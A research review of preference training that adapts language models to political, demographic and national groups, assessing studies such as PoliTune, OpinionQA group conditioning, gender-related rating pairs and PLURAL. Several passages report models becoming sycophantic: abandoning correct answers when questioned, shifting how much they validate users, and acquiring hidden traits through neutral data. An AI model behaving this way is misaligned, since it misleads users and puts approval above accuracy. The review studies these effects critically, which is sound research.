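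The starting checkpoint also matters, because a model without instruction training would have little instruction-following to lose, and almost any training on chat responses would improve it. The main text links to Meta-Llama-3-8B, which has had no instruction training, while the appendix names Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Instruct version is far more likely, because the untuned model would not come close to the MT-Bench score of 8.32.

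If the gains on Arena-Hard are real, the group preferences may have contributed little to them. The China model had by far the least training data and did no better than a simple persona prompt at satisfying its own group, yet it has the largest general gain. Most of the training pairs probably set a new answer against one that a user had complained about, so training on them would improve answers in general as well as fit them to the group's style. Liu and colleagues found that when a stronger model answered such questions again, without seeing the complaint, a reward model scored the new answer higher 86% of the time.

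Length is another possible cause. Step-by-step guidance and extra detail make answers longer, and model judges often favour longer answers, but the paper does not report response lengths. Mondal and colleagues could have separated the effect of better answers from that of group style by training on the same conversations with new answers that follow no rubric, but they did not run that comparison.

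## Thirteen American demographic groups: pairs made from opinion surveys

Researchers used DPO to give models a political leaning before applying it to demographic groups. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) started with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 picked out posts that expressed the intended ideology, wrote an instruction that each post could answer, and wrote a reply from each political side. In a right-leaning pair about checking sources, the chosen reply relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one on the New York Times and the BBC. With 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs and beta at 0.1, DPO moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in both directions and Mistral 7B to the right. The evidence was the models' results on the Political Compass,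 an online quiz, and GPT-4's ratings of their answers to five prompts, two of which were identical. Agiza and colleagues ran no general benchmark.

Each reply in a PoliTune pair expresses a language model's idea of what one side believes. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) instead describes DPO on 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from party manifestos. But groups such as women or people without a degree have no manifesto, so the obvious source of their preferences is an opinion survey.

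### From a survey answer to a preference pair

A study from August 2026 used survey answers to train models for 13 groups of Americans and measured whether this training changed the models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The data came from OpinionQA, which contains multiple-choice questions and individual answers from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The researchers divided respondents in five ways: by party (Democrats and Republicans, each including independents who lean toward it), gender (men and women), education (three levels), household income (three levels) and marital status (married or partnered, previously married, never married).

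For each of these divisions, the researchers trained on questions that its groups answered differently. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rewrote each question as a message a user might send to a chatbot, without listing the answer options. It then wrote replies of two to five sentences, each arguing for one of the survey's options, and the researchers discarded replies that refused or hedged. In each pair, the chosen reply argues for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argues for a different one. They made 30 pairs with varied wording from each question.

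One survey question was whether respondents had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans, so the two parties' models learned to prefer opposite replies. The conversion is a little awkward here because the question was about what people had done, but the generated reply has to be a defence of a view.

These pairs are closer to contrastive pairs than the ones Mondal and colleagues built from chat logs. The same model wrote both replies in each pair under the same instructions about length and tone, so the replies differ mainly in the view they defend. The training sets for the two parties contain the same pairs, with the chosen and rejected replies swapped.

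The researchers started from four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. For each model and group, they trained one adapter with DPO (beta = 0.1) and another with SFT on the chosen replies alone. They also tested a prompt that gave the user's group, such as "Education level: HS or less". This produced 156 conditioned models (4 models × 13 groups × 3 methods). The prompt is a weak baseline because it identifies the user's group but doesn't instruct the model to answer as that group would.

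### How far the models moved toward their groups

The researchers tested each model on about 265 new questions and counted how often the model's most probable option was also its group's most common answer. The average rate across all groups and starting models was 40% before training, 41% with the prompt, 45% after SFT and 47% after DPO.

A model could gain seven points without learning anything about a particular group. On many questions the most common answer is the same in every group, so a model that became better at picking popular answers would agree more with all of them. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions where two groups' most common answers differ. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

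| Method | Target group's answer | Other group's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.1% | 29.1% | 41.8% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 31.4% |

Under DPO, agreement with the target group rose by 11.5 points, while agreement with the other group fell by about one point. If training had only taught the models to pick popular answers, agreement with both groups would have risen. DPO and SFT reduced the models' use of answers that neither group favoured by almost the same amount. Under DPO, the models shifted entirely to the target group's answers, whereas under SFT they shifted partly to the other group's. SFT does not use rejected replies, so it has no examples that count against the other group's view.

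Some groups' models became much more distinct than others'. A group's own DPO model gave that group's answer more often than the models for the other groups in the same division did, by 27 points for party but only 7 for marital status. For middle-income and previously married people, the gap was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The gains in overall agreement were also unequal, although the groups within each division trained on the same questions with the same number of pairs. Agreement rose by 12.9 points for Democrats and 6.8 for Republicans, and by 9.2 points for women and 2.8 for men. After training, the Republican models matched Republicans on 41.7% of questions, barely above the 40.5% on which the untrained models matched Democrats. People who had never married also gained more than married people, but the 95% interval for that difference starts at 0.1 points,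 and with 11 such comparisons, one result this marginal could easily be due to chance. None of the comparisons by education or income showed a clear difference.

The gap between the parties may exist because the starting models already leaned left, so training on the Republican pairs had to overcome an existing preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support for this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, where they took models that already favoured one party's answers and trained them further on mixtures of both parties' answers. SFT on a balanced mixture brought every model back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance.

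The August study's results fit that pattern. Democrats gained only about one point more than Republicans under SFT, but six points more under DPO. DPO still gave both parties larger gains than SFT did. The gap between women and men was at least as large under SFT as under DPO, so it needs a different explanation. The researchers suggest several, including that some groups agree more among themselves than others, but they tested none. They note that training on random splits of the respondents would help separate the effect of the group from that of its data.

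### Repeated runs and unseen topics

Each adapter in the August study was trained only once, as in Mondal and colleagues' experiment, but results may vary only modestly between DPO runs. When Liu and colleagues trained with three random seeds, the agreement scores of models trained with SFT and then DPO typically varied by 1 to 2 points on a 100-point scale. Their score measures something slightly different, but variation of this size would not explain a six-point gap that appears in all four starting models, though it could explain many of the smaller differences.

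Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that DPO on survey data reliably moves a model toward a party, in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They also used OpinionQA, but had each model write eight candidate replies to each question. Simulated Democrats and Republicans then ranked the replies by how much support each answer had in their party, and the highest- and lowest-ranked replies formed a pair. One copy of each model learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one.

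Törnberg and colleagues repeated the procedure five times on each of three models and tested the copies on 160 new questions that strongly divide the parties. The two copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), 12% for Mistral 7B and 21% for GPT-OSS (20 billion). Some differences may be noise, since the experiment had no pair of models trained on the same audience. But in all 15 runs, the copy trained on the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats.

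The effect depended heavily on the strength of training. With one pass through the data at a third of the learning rate, instead of two passes at the full rate, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on fewer than 4% of the questions. In a separate test on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased disagreement from 21% to 33%, although the extra users mostly repeated the same preferences.

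The training also affected topics it had not covered. Törnberg and colleagues trained models without any questions on one broad area, such as foreign policy or economic policy, then tested them on that area. Qwen kept from two-thirds to more than four-fifths of its partisan difference, depending on the prompt's wording. Mistral showed a stable effect mainly on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's answers differed without consistently following party lines. So some models learn more than just the answers to particular questions when trained on survey pairs, which makes changes in behaviour outside politics more plausible.

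### What changed in the models' sycophancy

The August study used three tests to measure sycophancy in seven ways. None of the tests specified which group a trained model was supposed to represent.

In the first test, the models answered factual questions with and without a hint about what the user believed. One measure was the average change in accuracy over three kinds of hint, one of which gave the right answer. The other was the accuracy lost under the two kinds that pointed to a wrong answer. In the second test, the user asked after each answer whether the model was sure. The researchers recorded the share of correct answers that the model then abandoned, and the overall loss of accuracy.

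The third test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 on validation (how much it affirms the writer's feelings), indirectness (how much it hedges) and framing (how far it accepts the writer's account). Three people who rated 30 replies agreed fairly well on validation and indirectness but less well on framing.

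Changes in validation and the two measures from the "are you sure" test depended on the target group, while changes in the other four measures did not clearly do so. For validation, the target group accounted for 44% of the variation between DPO models, compared with 18% when the researchers shuffled the group labels. A strict correction for running seven tests would leave only the share of abandoned answers statistically significant, but repeated scoring also supports the validation result. The judge scored a fixed set of replies five times and rated the Democratic models as more validating than the Republican ones every time.

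| Starting model | Agreement with own party (Dem. / Rep.) | Validation, 1 to 5 (Dem. / Rep.) | Correct answers abandoned (Dem. / Rep.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.9% / 40.5% | 2.60 / 2.31 | 7.6% / 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1% / 41.7% | 2.96 / 2.65 | 7.7% / 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% / 41.3% | 2.66 / 2.54 | 18.5% / 25.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53.2% / 43.2% | 3.50 / 3.14 | 6.4% / 7.5% |

Compared with the untrained models, validation rose in the Democratic models by about as much as it fell in the Republican ones. The fall appeared in all four starting models and the rise in three. These changes are small, and the two parties' models differed by about 0.3 points on average. In the "are you sure" test, the Democratic models abandoned fewer correct answers than the untrained ones, but the Republican models did not show an equally consistent increase.

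The two parties' training pairs were the same replies with the labels swapped, so the mirror-image results must come from which views each model learned to prefer, and may have little to do with flattery. In one of the Reddit posts, an employee took five hours off while his grandmother was in hospital and later had a dispute with his supervisor about a lunch break. The Democratic model's reply was that he was not at fault and that the employer might have a staffing problem, while the Republican model's reply defended workplace policies. The most similar training question was about reducing working hours for one's family, so both models seem to have applied the view they had learned to a new case.

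In another post, a father would not let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The Democratic model's reply described him as a concerned parent but questioned his decision, while the Republican model's reply supported him with less warmth. A general shift toward pleasing the user would not explain why the Democratic model's reply was both more critical and more comforting. These two posts were among the ten with the largest gaps between the parties, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

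An average over the seven measures would hide much of this. The typical shift was about twice as large when the researchers ignored the direction of each shift as when they let increases and decreases cancel out. Nine of the 52 DPO models had an average shift close to zero even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation. This is a good reason to report the measures separately, but not evidence of a meaningful pattern within each group, because seven independent shifts in random directions would cancel out even more, with a ratio of about 2.6 ($\sqrt{7}$) instead of 2.

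The same problem can occur within a single measure. Three of the four starting models became more accurate after the user asked whether they were sure, because they corrected more wrong answers than they introduced. They still abandoned between 7% and 16% of their correct answers.

### DPO and SFT on the same pairs

Each DPO model has an SFT counterpart trained on the same pairs, with the same starting model, adapter size and number of passes through the data, so the study can compare the two methods unusually directly. Only the learning rate differed, at 0.000005 for DPO and 0.00001 for SFT. The researchers used one rate per method without searching for the best, so a different choice might narrow the gap.

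DPO increased agreement more than SFT in 83% of the 52 comparisons. It also changed the style of the models' replies less. SFT made replies to the Reddit posts less indirect in all 52 cases, by more than one point on the five-point scale. It lowered validation in 81% of cases, while DPO lowered it in 46% and raised it about as often. SFT probably had this effect on indirectness because every chosen reply takes a firm stance, and the model learns this directness along with the opinion. In DPO, the rejected reply is just as direct, so the pair contains no preference for directness.

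A more direct reply isn't necessarily worse, and the researchers call these changes side effects rather than harm. On the factual tests, where some changes are clearly harmful, neither method did consistently better. The SFT versions of OLMo 3 lost 11.9 points of accuracy on average when the user suggested a wrong answer, compared with 4.2 points for the DPO versions. But the DPO versions of Llama 3.1 abandoned 23.3% of their correct answers when questioned, compared with 18.2% for the SFT versions.

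The prompt moved the sycophancy measures about as much as DPO did, but it increased agreement with the group by only one point.

### Evidence on general ability

The August study included no instruction-following benchmark. Both of its factual tests begin with the model answering a question unaided, so the accuracy of those first answers before and after training could have served as a rough check on ability. The results tables omit it and give only differences, such as the accuracy lost after a misleading hint. A model that had become much worse at answering questions could produce the same differences.

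Liu and colleagues came closer to filling this gap. They trained models on OpinionQA questions where two groups' majority answers differ, comparing groups by party, education and religion. For each comparison they made 11 training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They tested the models on eight benchmarks, including IFEval, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

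The balance of opinions had no systematic effect on these scores. Scores on IFEval, MMLU and GSM8K occasionally varied more, mostly after SFT, but in no consistent direction. Whatever the mixture, most trained models scored lower than their starting models on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, while IFEval scores rose for some models and fell for others. Any loss of general ability therefore seems to come from training on opinions at all, and to depend little on whose opinions they are.

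This evidence has two weaknesses for anyone planning to adapt a chatbot. The starting models had received no instruction training, so they had little instruction-following ability to lose. The preference training also taught them to answer with only an option number, unlike the conversational replies in the August study. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training usually also reversed, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. Pairs of written replies avoid this problem, but the August study did not test its models on the eight benchmarks.

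### One answer per group

A group-conditioned model from the August study represents its group by a single answer to each question. If 45% of a group choose one option and 40% choose another, training on the pairs teaches the model to reject the second option as strongly as one that nobody chose. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that has to give an answer, but it means the model represents the group poorly in a simulated survey.

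Adding the minority's answers to the training data might not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. On questions covered in training, a model trained on mostly Democratic answers leaned even further toward them than its data did. Mixing in up to five times as many general exam questions barely reduced the effect.

A model could reproduce the spread of answers to each question and still combine answers to different questions in unrealistic ways. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using ten groups and 193 questions from the international World Values Survey. They used OpinionGPT, a set of existing adapters for the small model Phi-3 Mini. Each adapter had been trained on Reddit posts by members of one group, such as Germans, women or conservatives, rather than on preference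 pairs. For comparison, they prompted the original Phi-3 Mini to answer as a member of each group.

On individual questions, the adapters came closer to the real spread of answers than the unmodified model did for every group, and closer than the prompts did for eight of the ten. The adapters often produced more disagreement within a group than the survey found, while the prompts produced less, sometimes so little that the model gave the same answer every time.

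Williams and colleagues tested how the answers fit together by calculating each group's average answer to every question and measuring which averages rise and fall together across the groups. In the survey, for instance, groups that care more about family might also care more about respect for authority. The researchers then scored how closely this pattern of correlations matched the one in the human data, with 1 meaning the same pattern and 0 meaning no relation.

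| Source of answers | Match with the human pattern, by question | Match, by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Two random halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Neither method came close to the human pattern, and the adapters did worse than the prompts here, although they had done better on single questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters diverge from one another, whereas prompts all rely on one model's representation of how groups differ. The test is limited because each correlation uses only ten group averages and the groups overlap (a German conservative woman belongs to three of them). Since it compares averages, it measures how groups differ and not whether a single simulated person holds a believable set of opinions.

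The August study also trained a separate adapter for each group and scored its models one question at a time. Agreement did improve, but this does not show whether the 13 models differ from one another as the 13 groups do.

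## Pairs made from the ratings of men and women, liberals and conservatives, Black and White raters

Researchers can ask people to rate a chatbot's responses instead of turning survey answers into replies. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. They then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

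### From ratings to preference pairs

All the prompts concern gender, and many come from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. Wizard-Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering, generated the responses. It was given either no special instruction or an instruction to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality. Ali and colleagues selected 1,761 combinations of a prompt and a single response.

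Each participant saw five randomly chosen responses and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, stereotyped about gender, and helpful. This gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, with about three raters per response.

Each rating applies to one response, but DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. According to the supplement, the chosen response is the one participants rated higher on the quality in question, and the rejected response is the one rated lower. For toxicity, "higher" presumably means less toxic. Ali and colleagues don't explain how they matched the responses. They plausibly paired answers that Wizard-Vicuna gave to the same prompt under different instructions, such as an empathetic answer and a patriarchal one.

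If so, the two ratings in a pair usually came from different people, because one participant was unlikely to draw two responses to the same prompt. A strict rater may have scored one response and a lenient rater the other, so the ranking partly reflects which rater saw which response. The responses would also differ in much more than the quality being taught, which makes these pairs less contrastive than the August study's.

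### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each demographic trait with a regression that held the others constant. They report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives and Black participants rated them as 27% and 44% more emotionally aware than liberals and White participants did. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the figure for sensitivity.)

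These percentages describe odds, so the differences in agreement rates are smaller than they suggest. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, their odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the men's odds ratio of 0.821 gives odds of 0.55, or 35% of men. For emotional awareness, 40% agreement among White participants would correspond to about 49% among Black participants. Germans and Americans did not clearly differ on any of the five qualities.

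People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a group's ratings don't reflect a single shared preference. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Across the whole sample, raters gave different answers in 85.3% of cases. That figure overstates how often people held opposing views, because it counts any difference, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

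### How the trained models differed

The researchers trained adapters for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All seven were "uncensored" versions, which other developers had altered or trained to refuse less, so they had plenty of room to become less toxic. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Two human experts scored 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on average.

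The table shows the difference between the two groups' models, pooled over the seven starting models. The last column gives the p-value for the quality those models were not trained on.

| Comparison | Quality trained | Difference on that quality | p-value for the other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.50 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.88 |
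| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.86 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini found about five more answers in every hundred emotionally aware. All three differences on the trained quality are statistically significant, but the p-values don't account for chance in who took part, because the seven models learned from the same ratings. The risk of a chance difference is greatest in the comparison by ethnicity. Only 138 participants were Black, and they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, with an equal number taken from White participants. Training models on random halves of the participants would have shown how large a gap can arise by chance.

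Conservatives and Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings displayed less emotional awareness. More generous scoring alone can't explain this, because DPO uses only the order of two responses, and a group that rated everything one point higher would produce the same pairs. The groups may have ranked the responses differently, or one group's ratings may have contained more ties or noise, in which case its model learned less. The published comparison can't separate these explanations because it compares the groups' models only with each other, not with the untrained model.

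The experiment also doesn't show that any model moved toward its group's preferences. No Black or conservative participant judged the trained models' answers. GPT-4o-mini scored them, and its scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those White liberals would give.

### Side effects on the other quality and on general knowledge

Ali and colleagues conclude from the last column of the table that training on a group's ratings causes no unintended shifts in unrelated qualities. This narrow test compared two trained models with each other, so any side effect they shared would have cancelled out.

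In the fourth experiment, training on everyone's toxicity ratings had the side effect of raising emotional awareness by 0.068 relative to the untrained models, almost as much as training on emotional awareness itself did (0.083). Training on emotional awareness likewise lowered toxicity by about 0.15. The two qualities are closely related, as one would expect, since the less toxic of two answers is often also the kinder one. The null results therefore suggest that side effects depend little on whose ratings the model learned from, but they don't show that side effects are absent.

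In the supplement, Ali and colleagues report testing each of the seven starting models and its 17 fine-tuned versions on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general benchmark of exam questions that Liu and colleagues also used. They present the results as background on the models' abilities, but the results also provide a rough check on whether fine-tuning damaged those abilities. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points across the 42 versions trained on a single group's ratings. It rose by an average of 2.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and fell by an average of 0.6 points for the other six models.

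Most of the individual changes are too small to interpret, since a score near 57% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. Two of the starting models scored 23.6% and 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would give, so the test could not detect any loss of knowledge in them. Qwen started at 56.9%, which is low for a model of its size, possibly because of the answer format rather than the difficulty of the questions. Training may have changed how well it handled that format.

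The MMLU results suggest there was no large loss of knowledge. They are little evidence about instruction-following, because a model can keep its knowledge of history and still ignore a word limit. Ali and colleagues did not run any of the four instruction-following benchmarks, and their other two measures are both about tone.

### Keeping or removing disagreement

Ali and colleagues compared five rules for handling disagreement when three people rate the same response. For each rule, they trained on toxicity ratings from all participants. The table gives the change in toxicity relative to the untrained models.

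| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting and six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement among raters is informative and that removing it silences minority views.

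The second row of the table counts against that explanation. Averaging also removes disagreement, since it leaves one rating per response, yet it worked about as well as keeping all the ratings. Both methods use every rater's answer, whereas the other rules discard information. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, no rating is the most common, so majority voting picks one at random and ignores the other two. With about three raters and five options, this must happen often, which would explain why majority voting did barely better than taking one person's answer.

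Requiring full consensus discards the most responses. If raters disagreed in 85% of cases, only about 260 of the 1,761 responses remain, and each preference pair needs two of them for the same prompt. The weak result may therefore come from the small number of pairs. Ali and colleagues did not train on a random subset of the same size, which would have separated the effect of consensus from that of data quantity.

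In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) ran that control on a different task, deciding whether social media posts are sexist. Six people had labelled each post. In each pair, the chosen response was the majority's label (yes or no) and the rejected response was the opposite. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. F1 is an accuracy score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1.

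| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Highest agreement, all unanimous | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Highest agreement, half the data | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Evenly split labels only | 665 | 0.653 |

Here, dropping every disputed post did no harm, and choosing pairs by agreement was no better than choosing them at random. On two models with 3 billion parameters, training on the 30% of pairs with the highest agreement gave scores 1 to 4 points lower than training on all of them, but Wang and colleagues found that a random 30% did about as well. With only 554 pairs, unanimous posts did worse than random ones on one of these small models and about equally well on the other. Training on the evenly split posts made GPT-4o worse than it was before. This is unsurprising, because a three-to-three vote has no majority, so the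 "chosen" label is arbitrary.

Together, the two studies give little reason to think that disagreement between raters is valuable in itself. Discarding disputed items seems to do harm mainly because it leaves fewer pairs. But sexism detection has only two possible answers, so this result may not carry over to conversation, where raters more often disagree because their tastes differ.

Some researchers keep all the ratings but give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. In *RE-PO* (2025), this method beat ordinary DPO on a general chat benchmark. If groups have different tastes, members of a small group could look unreliable just because they often disagree with the majority.

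### Rating scales and online reinforcement learning

Ali and colleagues also tested whether finer rating scales help. They merged the five categories into three, or into two after removing neutral ratings, and trained on each version. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five categories, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

DPO uses only the order of the responses, so a finer scale can help only by changing which pairs exist and how they are ordered. Two responses rated "disagree" and "strongly disagree" form a pair on a five-point scale but tie on a two-point scale, which provides no pair. The advantage of the finer scale is therefore probably another effect of having more data. Every participant used the five-point scale, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail afterwards, not of asking people a simpler question.

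The last experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several new answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
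|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO's effect was eight times as large as GRPO's on toxicity and three times as large on emotional awareness. This gap is surprising because Lambert reports that online methods usually do slightly better than DPO. The supplement defines the GRPO reward as a human rating converted to a number between 0 and 1, but people had rated only Wizard-Vicuna's original responses. Ali and colleagues don't explain how the new answers generated during GRPO training got their ratings. If every new answer inherited the rating of the original response, all the answers to a prompt would have earned the same reward, and the model would have had nothing to learn from. Without that detail, the result is weak evidence against online methods in general.

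DPO on toxicity pairs alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, compared with 0.159 when those pairs were pooled with the emotional awareness pairs. Pooling also brought no clear gain in emotional awareness over training on either quality alone.

### Do a group's opinions pass through neutral conversations?

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, the raters judged the same qualities that the researchers later measured. A model could also absorb a group's opinions from ratings of everyday conversations, and this side effect would be harder to see. Researchers at Anthropic have shown that something similar can happen between models. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

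In *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford tested whether human raters can pass on their views in this way. They describe the work as "purely preliminary and exploratory". They used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries score chatbot responses. After removing conversations about values or controversial topics, they took about 600 preference pairs each from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. They then ran DPO with LoRA on four copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

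The test for opinions used GlobalOpinionsQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international surveys. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers with the actual distribution of answers in each country, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. If the ratings had passed on opinions, each model should have matched its own country better than the other models did, but none did so reliably. All four models scored about 0.74 for the US and the UK and between 0.70 and 0.72 for Chile and Mexico, and the Chilean model did relatively poorly on Chile.

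The researchers also compared the writing style of the US and UK models on 30 neutral prompts. For three of the 22 features they measured, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. All three differences are small, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 22 features. A classifier that tried to identify the model from these features was right 52.7% of the time, with a spread of almost 10 points between test runs, which is not reliably better than guessing. These results are weak evidence for even the subtle stylistic fingerprint that the write-up describes.

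The null result on opinions is also weak evidence, because the training signal was so small. The researchers chose a model with half a billion parameters, partly to save computing power, and they don't report whether each trained model favoured its own group's choices on new neutral pairs. If the models barely learned their group's preferences for everyday answers, we would expect no change in opinions, even if learning those preferences well would cause one.

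Some of the pairs may also have been noisy. The researchers required the chosen response to score at least two points higher than the rejected one on PRISM's 100-point scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same response to the same prompt two scores that were 15 to 90 points apart. These cases came from a search only for large discrepancies, so they don't show how common such discrepancies are, but a two-point gap clearly doesn't show a firm preference.

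Other experiments show that DPO can transmit unintended traits. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters became more sycophantic after training on seemingly neutral pairs. They picked up the trait from the models that had written the responses. When the chosen responses come from a more sycophantic model than the rejected ones, every pair can contain traces of that difference. To prevent this, the paper proposes taking both responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy. Raters have much less opportunity to transmit their traits, because they only choose between texts that somebody else has written.

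Raters do seem to pass on their preferences for visible features of the text. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested DPO on a dataset with real, identified annotators and found that every model tested picked up their shared bias toward certain lengths and formatting. Raters would pass on their opinions too only if a group's choices between neutral answers were related to its political views and the model could learn that relation from a few hundred examples. Pairs that argue for opinions outright don't need to meet these conditions, and in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), the August study of 13 groups, training on such pairs did change how models treated users in unrelated conversations.

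## Training a model for one country or culture

A model may correctly identify calling an older person by their first name as impolite in China, yet still advise a user there to put personal ambition ahead of family. Preference pairs can teach either cultural knowledge or values. Training on knowledge pairs might also raise ordinary benchmark scores, because the rejected response is wrong or lacks detail. When the pairs teach values, both responses can be accurate and well written, so there is no obvious reason to expect a general gain. Microsoft's writing models for the US and China mainly learned style, while several newer datasets target values or knowledge directly.

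### Value pairs from a survey of 92 countries

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 groups about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about facts (whether elections are fair) and personal habits (how often someone attends religious services). They then sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

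For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's demographic details, the questions and the answers. It wrote five dilemmas that such a person might bring to a chatbot. Each dilemma came with a preferred reply that follows the survey answers and a dispreferred reply that argues for a contrasting position. A second prompt expanded both replies to the length and tone of a normal chatbot answer. In one pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it and recommends reporting the dangers through official channels. This gives 20,500 pairs per country and 410,000 in total, although the paper reports roughly 500,000.

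Both replies come from the same kind of prompt and differ mainly in the position they defend, so the pairs are close to contrastive, like those in the August study of American groups. But the August study used each group's most common answer, while PLURAL uses each respondent's own. If 70% of a country's respondents value obedience and 30% don't, similar dilemmas appear with opposite labels in those proportions, and the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The model should learn to lean toward the majority's view without treating the minority's as unacceptable.

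Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers, though a few contained odd details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan. They also trained a classifier to guess a respondent's country from the average difference between that person's preferred and dispreferred replies. It chose correctly among five countries 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% when it used the original survey answers and 20% for random guessing. The conversion to pairs therefore kept most of the information that distinguishes the countries.

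### Movement toward each country's values

The researchers trained separate LoRA adapters (rank 16) for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe on about 18,000 preference pairs each. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and used DPO with a beta of 0.1 for one pass through the data.

The effect was measured with a different survey, GLOBE, which scored 62 societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini rated every answer from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance, across the nine dimensions, between the model's mean score and the country's GLOBE score.

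Training reduced the error for all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Including the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt, which are in effect the correct answers, often did not reduce the error at all.

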